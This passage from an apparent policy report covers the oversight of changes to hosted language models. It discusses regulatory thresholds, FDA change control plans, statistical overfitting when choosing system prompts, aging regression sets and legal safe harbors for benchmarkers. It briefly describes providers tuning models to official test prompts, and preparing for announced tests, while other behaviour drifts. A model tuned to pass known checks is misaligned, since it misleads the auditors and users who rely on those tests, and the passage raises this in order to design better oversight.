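Abraham and Bucknall object that terms such as "material" and "substantial" rarely come with thresholds for behavior. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns finetuning. Rewriting a system prompt takes almost no computing power but can change thousands of answers.

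California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a poor incentive, because a vague promise to retest is safer for them than a precise one.

American rules for medical devices offer a more exact template. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. Changes that follow the approved plan need no new application. The plan is much like a release gate that a regulator has checked in advance. A manufacturer that built a device on a hosted language model would have trouble following such a plan if its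 supplier could change the model without notice.

### Tuning to the test, old questions and restrictive terms

Any fixed test can lose its value once people work towards it. Abraham and Bucknall accept that providers might keep their models' answers to the official prompts stable while other answers drift. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they expect this to reduce the problem rather than solve it.

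The charity could make the same mistake by accident. Suppose staff try 20 versions of the system prompt on the same 1,000 questions, and every version has a true failure rate of 3%. If their failures vary independently, the best version will fail about 2% of the time by luck. Staff would choose it and believe they had fixed the assistant. They can avoid this by testing the chosen version on questions they didn't use to choose it.

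Regression sets also become less representative as answer keys age and users change. Replacing every question would make new marks impossible to compare with old ones. A compromise is to keep most of the set, check its answer key before each round, and add questions from recent traffic. Staff should report the results for old and new questions separately, since lower marks on the new ones may only mean that they are harder.

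Poor records make comparisons harder still. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published test results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of the cases. A lower score on a repeated test may therefore come from different settings rather than a change in the model. The paper's reporting format includes an optional label for tests that are out of date or have been replaced by a newer version.

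Terms that restrict benchmarking may also expose outsiders who run these checks to legal risk. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. A dispute between two rivals is weak evidence of how a company would treat academics, but a university that publishes unflattering comparisons might worry. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing by auditors and researchers, who could be required to disclose their methods, work non-commercially and notify the provider. Advance notice would need careful timing, because a provider that knew when a test was coming could prepare for it.
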